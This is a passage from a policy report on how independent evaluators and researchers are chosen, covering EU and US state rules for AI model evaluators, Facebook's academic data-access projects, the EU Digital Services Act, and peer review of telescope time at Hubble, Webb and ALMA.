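The code sets no place or deadline for publishing selection criteria, so anyone comparing them has to search company by company. Outsiders already use the code to judge companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's terms on evaluators with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

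### Ties that disqualify an evaluator

The European Commission's code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. Financial dependence is a matter of degree, and the code sets no percentage at which it begins. A $200,000 payment from the company is 2% of the income of an evaluator that earns $10 million a year, which could easily manage without it, but half the income of one that earns $400,000. "Operational dependence" must have a fairly narrow meaning, because every evaluator relies on the company for access to the model, and none would qualify on a broad reading.

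Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, through a network called the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and Transluce itself on the launch programme. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has described how it follows the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, and its public reports state whether they did. It refuses money that depends on the results and does not let AI developers control its research, but it handles other possible conflicts of interest by disclosing them.

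AEF-1 also covers what happens after an evaluator is admitted. A company can see SecureBio's report in advance and point out confidential business information, but it cannot have a result removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers if redactions materially affect its conclusions or if its access was insufficient. Readers still have to trust the evaluator to declare its own ties.

A company can influence what an evaluator publishes without paying it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, its raw reasoning and the version without the usual safeguards. Measure 3.5 sets out much the same access for models on sale. But METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it. METR could still count as independent under the code, since the right to approve a post doesn't give OpenAI control over the conclusions,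 though it does give OpenAI some say in how much of them the public can read.

Under an Illinois law signed on July 7, 2026 (SB 315), AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflict-of-interest screening. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

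These auditors have a narrower job than evaluators. They check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets minimum standards for their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). An early version applied only to audits that another state law requires an independent auditor to do, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. California does not require such audits of frontier developers, so the rules may have little effect on them for now. A version from March 2026 prohibited conflicts of interest, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A later version, published by the news organisation CalMatters, exempted licensed accountants from some of the independence rules under certain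 conditions. The final wording may differ from both.

The table applies the European, AEF-1 and Illinois rules to five kinds of tie. It omits California because the state's general ban on conflicts of interest does not specify which ties count. Several entries are interpretations that a regulator or court might not share.

| Tie to the company | European code | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Illinois SB 315 |
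|---|---|---|---|
| A fee for the evaluation | Allowed unless the evaluator depends on it | Allowed, with disclosure | Presumably allowed, since the developer hires the auditor |
| A fee that depends on the result | Probably disqualifies | Disqualifies | Probably disqualifies |
| A small shareholding | Probably allowed | Must be disclosed | Disqualifies |
| Other business with the company | Disqualifies if it creates dependence | Must be disclosed | Uncertain |
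| Past joint research | Probably allowed | Must be disclosed if it could create a conflict | Probably allowed |

The European test can favour large firms over small nonprofits. Accenture might well pass despite its joint business group with Anthropic, because it is so big that it hardly depends on Anthropic. A nonprofit with six staff that earned most of its income from testing Anthropic's models would probably fail, even if it had no other dealings with the company. Under the rule proposed in the evaluators' open letter, the nonprofit would probably pass and Accenture would fail.

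The European, AEF-1 and Illinois rules do not seem to disqualify an evaluator for having worked with a company for years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, which can make them less likely to go easy on people they know well. But if only a few teams can test for a particular risk, a company may soon run out of replacements.

Money may be easier to deal with. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers how to separate payers from evaluators, including how a fund might collect and distribute the money. If companies paid into a common fund and the fund paid the evaluators, a small nonprofit could support itself through evaluation work without depending on any one company. The fund's managers would then have to decide which evaluators to pay, and the companies' staff would lose some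 control over who tests their models.

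## Selection by an outside body: Facebook's data and proposals for AI

In 2018 Facebook agreed to let a group of academics decide which researchers could study its data. The company had no vote on individual proposals, but it still held the data, and more than a year later researchers were still waiting for most of it. For its next large project, Facebook worked with two professors who invited people they knew. European law has since given regulators the power to choose researchers and to order platforms to give them data. Two proposals from 2024 would let outside bodies choose which researchers get access to AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the researchers in their own programmes.

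### Two groups of academics

The first project grew out of a scandal in which an academic collected data on Facebook users through an app and, in breach of his agreement with the company, sold it to a firm connected with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In April 2018, soon after this became public, Facebook announced that it would make data available for research on elections. Social Science One, the organisation that would run the project, opened in July, according to Campus Technology's *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study* (2018).

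Its founders were Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) starts from the problem that researchers need two things no company will give to the same person. They need full access to the company's data and to the people who understand it, and they need freedom to publish without the company's approval. Employees and consultants get the access, while outside academics keep their freedom to publish.

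King and Persily proposed dividing these between two groups. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements and could ask Facebook anything relevant about its data, systems and plans. In return, they would need approval to publish anything based on what they learned, and could not apply for the project's grants. Other researchers would apply for particular datasets and could publish whatever they found.

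The senior academics belonged to a commission of more than 80 scholars. According to Social Science One, there were three levels of confidentiality agreement, and only people who signed the strictest saw Facebook's proprietary information. The rest of the commission could still apply for grants, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

Selection worked as follows:

1. Facebook, the funders and Social Science One agreed on a broad topic, the effects of social media on democracy and elections.
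2. The commission found out what data Facebook had, identified questions that the data could answer and published a call for proposals.
3. Applicants got approval from an ethics board, usually at their own university, and submitted their proposals.
4. Several academics reviewed each proposal separately, and a panel then discussed it. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, helped to organise the reviews.
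5. Specialists in research ethics commented on the proposals that passed.
6. The commission made the final choice.

The last step eases the conflict between peer review and confidentiality. Reviewers could judge a proposal on its merits without knowing about a pending lawsuit or an unannounced product, and the commission could reject the proposal if it touched on one of these. But an applicant rejected despite excellent reviews might never learn whether the commission was protecting a real secret or had made a bad decision.

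Eight foundations with different political leanings, among them the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, paid for the research. They pooled their money, so none could back a favourite study. They also paid the academics who had signed the strictest agreements. Neither Facebook nor the foundations chose reviewers or grant recipients.

Facebook still had considerable influence. It appointed the first co-chairs jointly with the foundations, and the topic needed its approval. It could also intervene if a project would break the law, interfere with litigation, violate privacy or harm its "competitive standing", which could cover a lot of unwelcome research. If Facebook broke its promises, the commission's main sanction was to say so in public.

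### The data arrive late and incomplete

The commission chose its first research teams in April 2019, nine months after the launch, but most of the data they needed was not ready. In June the co-chairs, King and Persily (2019), admitted in *How to think about the Research Data Agreement with Facebook* to difficulties with the law, privacy and the partnership, but said that progress was speeding up. By August, 16 months after the announcement, Facebook had still not delivered what it had promised, and five of the foundations set a deadline and threatened to withdraw.

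In February 2020 Facebook released a large dataset about links that people had shared on the site. To protect privacy, it had added random noise to the figures, a technique called differential privacy. King and Persily had warned that this technique was not yet ready for every kind of data, so some of the delay probably came from a hard technical problem. But Facebook had promised the data before it knew how to deliver it, and the researchers had planned their work around that promise.

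The data also contained a serious error. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that its figures for the United States left out about half of its users there, those whose political leanings it could not clearly identify. An Italian researcher had noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published.

A gap like this can badly distort a result. Suppose 40% of users with clear political leanings share a news story in a given month, but only 10% of other users do. If the two groups are the same size, the true rate for all users is 25%. A researcher who sees only the first group would report 40%, and rechecking the calculations would not reveal the mistake.

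If the commission had chosen other teams, they would have waited just as long and received the same faulty figures, so neither the delay nor the error was a failure of selection. Examples of selection failures would be accepting a weak proposal because a reviewer knew the applicant, or choosing a researcher who then leaked the data.

The error does point to a weakness in another part of the design. The commission was supposed to assure other academics that the data were sound, and its members could ask Facebook for any information they needed to do this. But this helped only if they knew what to ask, and a few senior professors with other jobs were unlikely to find every error in a dataset of that size.

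Even when the original selection is fair, delays can change which researchers end up using the data. A tenured professor can wait 16 months for it, but a doctoral student with two years of funding has to find another project, so those who remain when the data arrives may be the ones with more secure positions.

Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the whole arrangement was reasonable for highly sensitive information about individuals but perhaps too elaborate for some other types of data. Similarly, a commission under confidentiality agreements might make sense for access to an unreleased AI model but would be excessive for $1,000 in credits.

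### Seventeen academics study an election

In 2020 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) agreed to a different kind of project, in which academics would work with its employees to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. King and Persily recommended two professors to lead the academic side, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to Reissman's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook (2020) announced that Stroud and Tucker had chosen 15 more researchers for their expertise.

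They did so by asking other members of Social Science One, and nearly everyone said yes. Five of the 17 academics were staff or former students of the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania. Annenberg is a leading centre for research on political communication, so a fair competition might have produced a similar result, but none was held, so nobody can tell.

Personal invitations had the advantage of speed. The opportunity came in the spring, and the experiments had to be running by the autumn. Social Science One had needed nine months to choose its first teams. If Stroud and Tucker had started a process that long in April, it would have ended in January 2021, two months after the election.

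To protect their independence, the academics refused any payment from Meta, so only researchers with a salary and support from elsewhere could take part. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, pointed out that many scholars in other countries could not afford to work on those terms. His comments appear in an interview by Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

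In return, the team could run experiments that would have been impossible from outside. For three months around the election, for example, some volunteers saw posts in chronological order, while others saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The first four papers came out in July 2023. The changes greatly altered what the volunteers saw, but the researchers found little or no effect on the volunteers' political attitudes.

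### Independence by permission

Wagner was the project's official independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, did 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the outside team, and could read drafts and internal documents. He concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for future work. He wrote that the researchers had "independence by permission" because Meta had decided how much independence to allow.

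He judged the project against several conditions for independent research, and discussed four of them with Hendrix:

| Wagner's condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The company should not be the study's only source of money | Not met. Meta paid for the study, though not for the academics' time |
| Researchers should have the raw data | Not met. Academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it |
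| Researchers should be able to learn how the platform works from people inside | Partly met. They learned a great deal, but perhaps only what they thought to ask |
| Researchers should influence the order of the work | Partly met. Both sides agreed on the order, with Meta guiding the discussion |

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. In one incident consistent with this, Meta refused a team's request for data on the connections between users. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have provided some data of this kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. OpenAI's embedded evaluators could have the same difficulty, since they may not know which records exist.

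The order of publication is just as hard to interpret. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and they expected these to show the smallest effects. Readers therefore saw the results most favourable to the company first. But the experiments were also the quickest studies to analyse, and a team with 17 papers to write had good reason to start with them.

Wagner also raised concerns about how the team was chosen. He said that limiting it to scholars with links to Social Science One was efficient, but that one could argue Meta had already vetted them. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his closing line in *Science*, in which he warned that academics would see more offers like this one, where a chosen few get remarkable data but give up real independence.

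The academics' public statements give a more favourable account than Wagner's, though they did not publish a point-by-point answer to him. Under the agreement, Meta could reject a study design only if it was impractical or raised legal or privacy problems, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say on each paper. One of them, Andy Guess of Princeton, told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that the set-up had protected users' privacy and the academics' intellectual freedom. Columbia Journalism Review reports that several researchers, and Wagner himself, said Meta supplied virtually all the data requested and did not try to influence the work.

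These accounts are compatible. Wagner agreed that the academics controlled their designs and conclusions and could not have done the research without Meta. He objected to relying on an arrangement that the company could shape at the start and decline to repeat. Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

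Some members of the team had criticised Facebook for years, Wagner said. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that when Meta claimed the first papers cleared its platforms of causing polarisation, Stroud replied in public that the papers did not support all of the company's statements. So the invitations did not produce a team that simply sided with Meta, but they may have left out good researchers whom neither Stroud nor Tucker knew.

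Tobacco and food companies also try to influence research, but scientists can often collect their own data on those products. Social media platforms have exclusive control of their data, as *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out. AI companies are somewhere in between, since anyone can pay to test a model that is on sale, but not an unreleased one.

### Regulators choose, and platforms must answer

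The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets researchers obtain internal data without the company's permission. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision. For many of the largest American companies, that country is Ireland.

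Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is paying for the research
- show that they can keep the data secure
- show that they need the data, and that the request is proportionate, for a study of systemic risks in the EU or of measures against them
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

If researchers meet these conditions, the regulator grants them "vetted researcher" status and orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it does not have the data or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides on the request.

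A company that fails to provide data can be fined under the Act, whereas under Social Science One it risked only embarrassment. Article 40 therefore addresses, at least on paper, the failure to supply data that held up the earlier project. Trade secrets could still cause long disputes, as they might under OpenAI's contract with Apollo, but a regulator would settle them.

The Act does not rank applicants. In principle, everyone who meets the conditions can get data, because giving a copy to one researcher leaves no less for others. The same approach would work for permission to test a public model, but it would not decide who gets a place inside an AI company, where more evaluators may qualify than there is room for.

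The conditions also exclude some people whom a company might accept. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) notes that EU law's definition of a research organisation may leave out groups that also do advocacy. A researcher with no institution would not qualify either.

Regulators could start to vet researchers on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement began with an easier part of Article 40, which gives researchers access to data that is already public and lets platforms handle the requests themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made these requests too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including X's treatment of researchers who wanted public data.

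These cases support the warning in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* (Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin, 2025) that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, or not at all, even when the law requires access. Casas et al. want pressure from the public and the media as well as regulators. Tucker, who co-led the 2020 study with Meta's permission, argued in a Brookings commentary in February 2026 that companies must help outside researchers get relevant data and should not block their findings.

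The Act may already cover some AI products. Harrington and Vermeulen write that it could apply when a very large platform builds a model into its service. Two European research and advocacy groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used Article 40 to ask Microsoft for data, including data on the public's use of Copilot, an assistant built on GPT-4. Such data could show what people ask an assistant and how it answers, but a safety researcher who wants to retrain the model or remove its safeguards would need a different law.

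### A safe harbour with outside vetting

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues criticised companies as gatekeepers and asked AI developers to make two promises. The legal promise was not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and the technical promise was not to close their accounts. Companies may struggle to tell these researchers from attackers, because both send the model harmful requests. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies could vet researchers, which would also save the companies work.

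Because this permission does not run out when it is granted, the vetting body would not have to rank applicants. It could approve 500 researchers if it had enough staff to check them. An applicant who planned to embarrass the company would have the same chance of approval as one who planned to help it.

However, a safe harbour would not give researchers anything the company does not already sell, and it would not pay for their queries. It would not have helped the Spanish team whose prompts OpenAI's filter rejected, because their account was never at risk.

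The company would also have to trust the outside body's judgement about which researchers are safe, and the Cambridge Analytica affair shows why it might hesitate. Social Science One addressed this by making the university a party to the agreement and checking the work as it went along, so that safety did not depend on one person's promise. An AI company could similarly keep its normal monitoring of vetted accounts and ask the outside body to investigate before closing one. In an emergency, it could suspend the account first and have the body review the decision within a few days.

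### Mozilla's independent programme

Harrington and Vermeulen wrote their report with support from the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. They looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers. They found that control over access lets developers favour research that fits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. The companies' selection processes may also be too understaffed or opaque for outsiders to trust.

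Seven of Harrington and Vermeulen's eight recommendations are for the industry, such as cheaper API access, a safe harbour and faster appeals for researchers whose accounts a company has blocked. The eighth, addressed to policymakers, is an access programme in which an outside body would mediate between companies and researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen expected their more ambitious ideas to need government action. That seems realistic after Facebook's experiment, in which the outside body had authority over the applicants but very little over the company.

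They also argue against leaving all outside research to a single organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, because this would create a bottleneck and narrow the range of expertise. A mediator could avoid this if it admitted many kinds of researcher, but it could become a bottleneck itself if one small office had to handle every request.

### How far companies have gone

Companies that signed the European code of practice have accepted part of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the companies still choose which evaluators it protects, while the proposal called for independent vetting.

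Mozilla's programme would be a bigger change, since OpenAI and Anthropic still select researchers themselves. Companies donate some credits through the US national AI research pilot, which has its own application process. This arrangement is closer to what Mozilla wanted, but researchers could also buy the credits.

An AI company that wanted to go further could copy Social Science One's two-group structure. A few insiders would learn which unreleased models were coming and what the company could safely share. Other researchers would review proposals on a general topic, such as deception or cyberattacks, without learning about any particular model. The insiders would then match the best proposals to the models.

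Finding insiders is harder in a small field, because insiders cannot apply for access themselves. Political science has thousands of scholars, so excluding ten of them hardly matters. But if only 40 people in the world could design a good test for a certain risk, appointing eight of them as insiders would remove a fifth of the possible applicants. The company could reduce the loss by appointing insiders for a single round, or by using experts who no longer run their own experiments.

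A selection process that takes nine months would also be too slow for a model that a company plans to release in six weeks. The outside body would have to approve researchers in advance and list them by subject. It could then fill places within days, but it would need to reopen the list regularly to give newcomers a chance.

After the outside body had chosen, the company could still withhold what it had promised. With credits, this is simple to prevent. If the company gave the body $1 million in credits at the start of the year, it could not later refuse a particular applicant by delaying the award. The company cannot hand over an unreleased model in the same way without taking the risk that Meta took with LLaMA. As long as the model stays on the company's servers, the outside body needs either an enforceable contract or a regulator's backing.

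## Telescope time: ranking by other applicants

Astronomers who want to use a large telescope submit proposals, and other astronomers rank them. In the latest rounds, applicants requested about 7 to 18 times as much time as was available on the Hubble, Webb and ALMA telescopes. Since 2021, ALMA has required most applicants to rank one another's proposals. When ALMA compared the results with those of its earlier panels, they were similar, and reviewers disagreed a great deal under both methods. Applicants can gain by ranking their competitors low, which hardly matters among 1,600 proposals but could decide the result among ten.

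### Demand at three telescopes

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the selection for the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. ALMA is a group of radio dishes in Chile that work together as one telescope. The table's Hubble figures come from Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, and from STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34*. The Webb figures come from a news page, STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*, and the ALMA figures come from an ALMA announcement (2026).

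| Telescope | Latest round | Proposals | Time requested | Time available | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | Cycle 34 | 780 | 20,487 orbits | Up to 2,700 orbits | About 7.5 |
| Webb | Cycle 6 | 3,639 | 138,460 hours | 7,700 hours | 18 |
| ALMA | Cycle 13 | 1,843 | More than 37,000 hours | About 4,300 hours | About 8.6 |

The last two ALMA entries are based on the assumption that ALMA offered as many hours as in the previous round, when the ratio was 7.0, according to ALMA (2025). ALMA divides its time among the regions that fund it, so applicants from some regions face worse odds than average. European astronomers asked for 10.2 times their share this year, according to ESO's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026).

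### From proposal to schedule at Webb

*JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes the round before the one in the table. Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals by the October 2025 deadline. STScI disqualified 75 for breaking its rules, for instance on length or anonymity, and sorted the rest by subject and size. It recruited more than 500 reviewers.

Requests for 20 hours or less went to reviewers who worked separately. Requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 panels, whose members first graded them individually. The panels then met online for four days to discuss and regrade the top 30 to 35%, so about two-thirds of these proposals were eliminated without discussion. Two committees met in person to consider the largest requests.

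STScI gave each panel the same share of the available hours as its applicants' share of the hours requested, so a panel whose proposals made up 10% of the requested hours had 10% of the available hours to award. This spares reviewers from comparing proposals about planets with proposals about distant galaxies, but a field can increase its share by asking for more time.

The panels make recommendations, and STScI's director makes the final selection. In March 2026 the institute announced 254 winners, about one in 11. Staff then checked that each observation was technically possible and did not repeat an earlier one. The new observing year began on July 1, eight and a half months after the deadline.

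The director can also award some time outside these rounds. STScI's *HST Proposal Categories* mentions proposals for "Director's Discretionary time", and ALMA has them too. This time can go to urgent observations, such as of an exploding star, that can't wait for the next deadline. It can also go to risky ones. In 1995 STScI's director, Robert Williams, used his time to point Hubble at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days, although some colleagues advised against it. The picture showed thousands of galaxies. A panel that averages its members' opinions might have given such a proposal a middling grade, which means rejection at these levels of demand.

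### Applicants as reviewers

Panels become harder to run as applications increase. Referees at the European Southern Observatory typically had more than 70 proposals each, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that by 2019 ALMA needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, three times as many reviewers as in its first round. They wrote about 68 reviews each on average, and many then had to travel to a meeting.

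In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed sharing this work among all applicants. They had noticed that some astronomers repeatedly avoided panel duty, or did it so badly that nobody invited them again. Under their plan, which became known as distributed peer review, applicants have to rank *n* other applicants' proposals for each one they submit, so someone who submits *m* proposals has to review *n* × *m*. This discourages people from submitting several weak ideas in the hope that one will win.

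To encourage careful reviewing, Merrifield and Saari suggested moving an applicant's own proposal up the list if their ranking agreed well with everyone else's. This would disadvantage lazy or spiteful reviewers, but also a reviewer who correctly saw that an unfashionable proposal was excellent, so the safest strategy would be to guess how others would rank the proposals.

In 2014, the Gemini Observatory tested the idea by asking Canadian applicants to rank one another's proposals after the normal deadline, then comparing their ranking with its regular committee's grades. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the two, and good agreement about the weakest proposals. But the applicants whose proposals the committee rated highest did not take part, so the test could not show whether applicants would recognise the best work. One person declined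 because they expected to win time anyway, and may have been among those top applicants. Gemini later used the method in a channel with monthly rounds, which it limits to 10% of its telescope time.

ALMA went much further. After a pilot with 249 proposals, it switched most of its main round to distributed peer review in 2021, which *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) describes as the first time any observatory had allocated most of its time this way. Only the very largest requests, about 2% of the total, still go to a panel. The current procedure, as described by ALMA and by Carpenter and Corvillón, has seven steps:

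1. Each team names one member as its reviewer, who may be a student. Reviewers describe their expertise and list their conflicts of interest.
2. Software gives the reviewer ten proposals for each one their team has submitted, so that every proposal gets ten reviews. It infers what reviewers know from the proposals they have written. Neither reviewers nor applicants learn the other side's names.
3. Reviewers have a week to report any conflicts in the set they have received.
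4. They rank the ten from 1 (strongest) to 10 and write comments on each. If they miss the deadline, ALMA may disqualify their own proposal.
5. They can then spend two weeks reading the other reviewers' anonymous comments and revising their own ranks. This step is optional.
6. For each proposal, ALMA discards the worst rank, averages the other nine and places the proposal on a single list.
7. Staff turn the list into an observing queue. ALMA's director approves it, followed by representatives of the regions.

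The process takes about four months. A high rank does not guarantee time, because staff also have to keep to each region's share and fill the hours when the weather is bad or the dishes are in an arrangement few applicants want. In 2025, ALMA gave high priority to 211 of 1,640 proposals and kept another 317 in reserve.

### Combining the ranks

Third place out of four is much worse than third place out of ten, so ranks from sets of different sizes need a common scale. Suppose that reviewer *j* ranks *m_j* proposals and puts proposal *i* in place *r_ij*. The normalised rank is (r_ij − 1)/(m_j − 1), which is 0 for first place and 1 for last. If *n* people review the proposal, its mean normalised rank is

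R_i = (1/n) × [(r_i1 − 1)/(m_1 − 1) + (r_i2 − 1)/(m_2 − 1) + … + (r_in − 1)/(m_n − 1)]

In the next table, five applicants compete for one place, and each ranks the other four.

| Reviewer | Rank for A | Rank for B | Rank for C | Rank for D | Rank for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
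| Mean normalised rank | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Applicant A received three first places and one second, so A's mean is (0 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.08, and A wins.

ALMA's reviewers each rank ten proposals, so ALMA can average the ranks directly. It then normalises the results within each area of astronomy, so that roughly the best 10% of galaxy proposals compete with the best 10% of star proposals. In 2021, when panels still handled some mid-sized requests, ALMA used similar arithmetic to merge the panels' lists with the applicants' list, according to *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022).

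A proposal's rank also depends on which other proposals are in its set. For a proposal better than 85% of the field, an average of 1.35 of the other nine will be better, but some sets will contain none and others three or four. Averaging its rank over ten sets removes most of this luck.

### How much reviewers agree

Carpenter and Corvillón compared eight rounds of panel review at ALMA with five of distributed review, covering about 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. Both work for the observatory, so they were assessing their employer's system. Their comparison was also observational. ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers in the same round that it introduced distributed review, and fashions in astronomy changed over the 14 years.

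The measure of agreement was how often two reviewers who had both read the same pair of proposals preferred the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. ALMA's applicants agreed 56–57% of the time, as did its panel members before they met. After discussion, panel members agreed 63–71% of the time.

Averaging across reviewers makes the ranking more reliable than these figures might suggest. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better and that every reviewer has the same chance *q* of spotting it. Two reviewers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.565 when *q* is about 0.68. A majority of nine such reviewers would choose the better proposal about 87% of the time. The calculation assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes and that there is a right answer, which Merrifield and Saari doubted.

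Individual ranks vary just as widely. About 26% of proposals at ALMA received both a first and a last place from different reviewers. The typical spread of the ranks for one proposal was 2.63 places, which gives

- uncertainty of an average of ten ranks = 2.63/√10 ≈ 0.83 places
- uncertainty of the difference between two such averages = 0.83 × √2 ≈ 1.2 places.

Two proposals whose average ranks differ by less than one place are therefore practically tied, and at ALMA many proposals near the cutoff are this close. Some funders choose among such proposals by lottery.

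Carpenter and Corvillón also simulated how the old panel members would have ranked sets of ten. The spread was 2.59 places with the scores from before their meetings, almost the same as the applicants', and 2.40 with the scores from afterwards. Senior panel members disagreed about as much as the applicants until they talked to one another, so the disagreement doesn't come from letting students and rivals do the reviewing.

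Discussion changed who won. Of the proposals in the top 15% before the panels met, 31% fell out of the top 15% afterwards, compared with 6.3% in distributed review, where people can only read one another's comments. But nobody knows whether discussion improved the choices. Panel members may have corrected each other's mistakes or followed whoever spoke with the most confidence.

A panel whose members agree after a meeting can still disagree with another panel. Carpenter and Corvillón cite several studies of this in grant funding. In the best known, from 1981, Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers judge 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already considered, and found that about a quarter of the decisions would have gone the other way. That is well short of perfect agreement but much better than chance, which would have produced disagreement on about half of the proposals,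 since the foundation had funded roughly half of them.

ALMA's two systems also favoured similar applicants. Under both, North American and European teams ranked above average and first-time applicants ranked below average. The top 15% of proposals covered 87% of the subjects that applicants proposed to study, under either method. We can't tell from this which method led to better astronomy, because Carpenter and Corvillón did not track what the winning projects discovered.

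### The quality and cost of the reviews

In 2025, 228 of ALMA's reviewers rated comments that others had written on proposals they knew. They rated 54% of the reviews high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low. Students' reviews did as well as professors', and reviewers who knew little about a subject did about as well as specialists. These ratings measure how useful the comments seemed to readers, who might not notice when a well-written review was wrong.

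Each applicant gets ten reviews, so the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A panel would have sent a single agreed report, and its chair could have stopped a careless reviewer. ALMA punishes people who don't submit their reviews, but someone who submits ten superficial ones on time keeps their place in the competition. The observatory's scientific advisory committee has recommended that ALMA consider making the second stage compulsory, so that reviewers at least see what others thought (ASAC, 2026).

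Distributed review also takes more work in total. The 158 panel members in 2019 wrote 10,702 reviews, about six per proposal. The 1,106 applicants who reviewed in 2025 wrote 15,931, or ten per proposal. But the applicants didn't have to travel, and they reviewed about 14 proposals each on average, far fewer than a panel member.

### Hiding the applicants' names

When reviewers know who wrote a proposal, they may judge the person instead of the idea. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that Hubble proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women in all 11 rounds studied. The gap in any single round was small enough to be chance, but if men and women were equally likely to come out ahead each time, the odds of men doing so in all 11 rounds would be about 1 in 2,000. From 2001 to 2012, men succeeded 23% of the time and women 19%, according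 to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019).

STScI hid applicants' names from reviewers in 2018. In that first round, 8.7% of women's proposals succeeded, compared with 8.0% of men's. The difference is less than one success per 100 proposals, so on its own it shows only that the old gap did not appear that year. The reviewers' rankings are better evidence. *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (2021) summarises a 2020 study which found that male reviewers ranked women's proposals lower than men's before the change but not after it.

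Later accounts differ on how much the gap closed. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) says that hiding names effectively removed it. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) gives a remaining difference of 9.3%, apparently in men's favour. If this is a relative difference, the comparable figure for 2001 to 2012 is 21% (23 is 21% more than 19), so hiding names would have removed about half of the gap.

At ALMA, proposals led by men and women ranked about equally both before and after the observatory hid the names. Proposals from people who had applied in every round ranked well above average when panels reviewed them, but much of that advantage later disappeared. It began to shrink in 2019, two years before most applicants became reviewers, when ALMA shuffled the list of team members so that reviewers couldn't tell who led the team. This suggests that some of the advantage had come from reputation.

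Keeping applications anonymous takes effort. Applicants for time on Webb cannot identify earlier work as their own, describe their team's expertise or mention that the project is a student's thesis. In a small field, reviewers may still guess who the applicant is.

### Ranking a rival last

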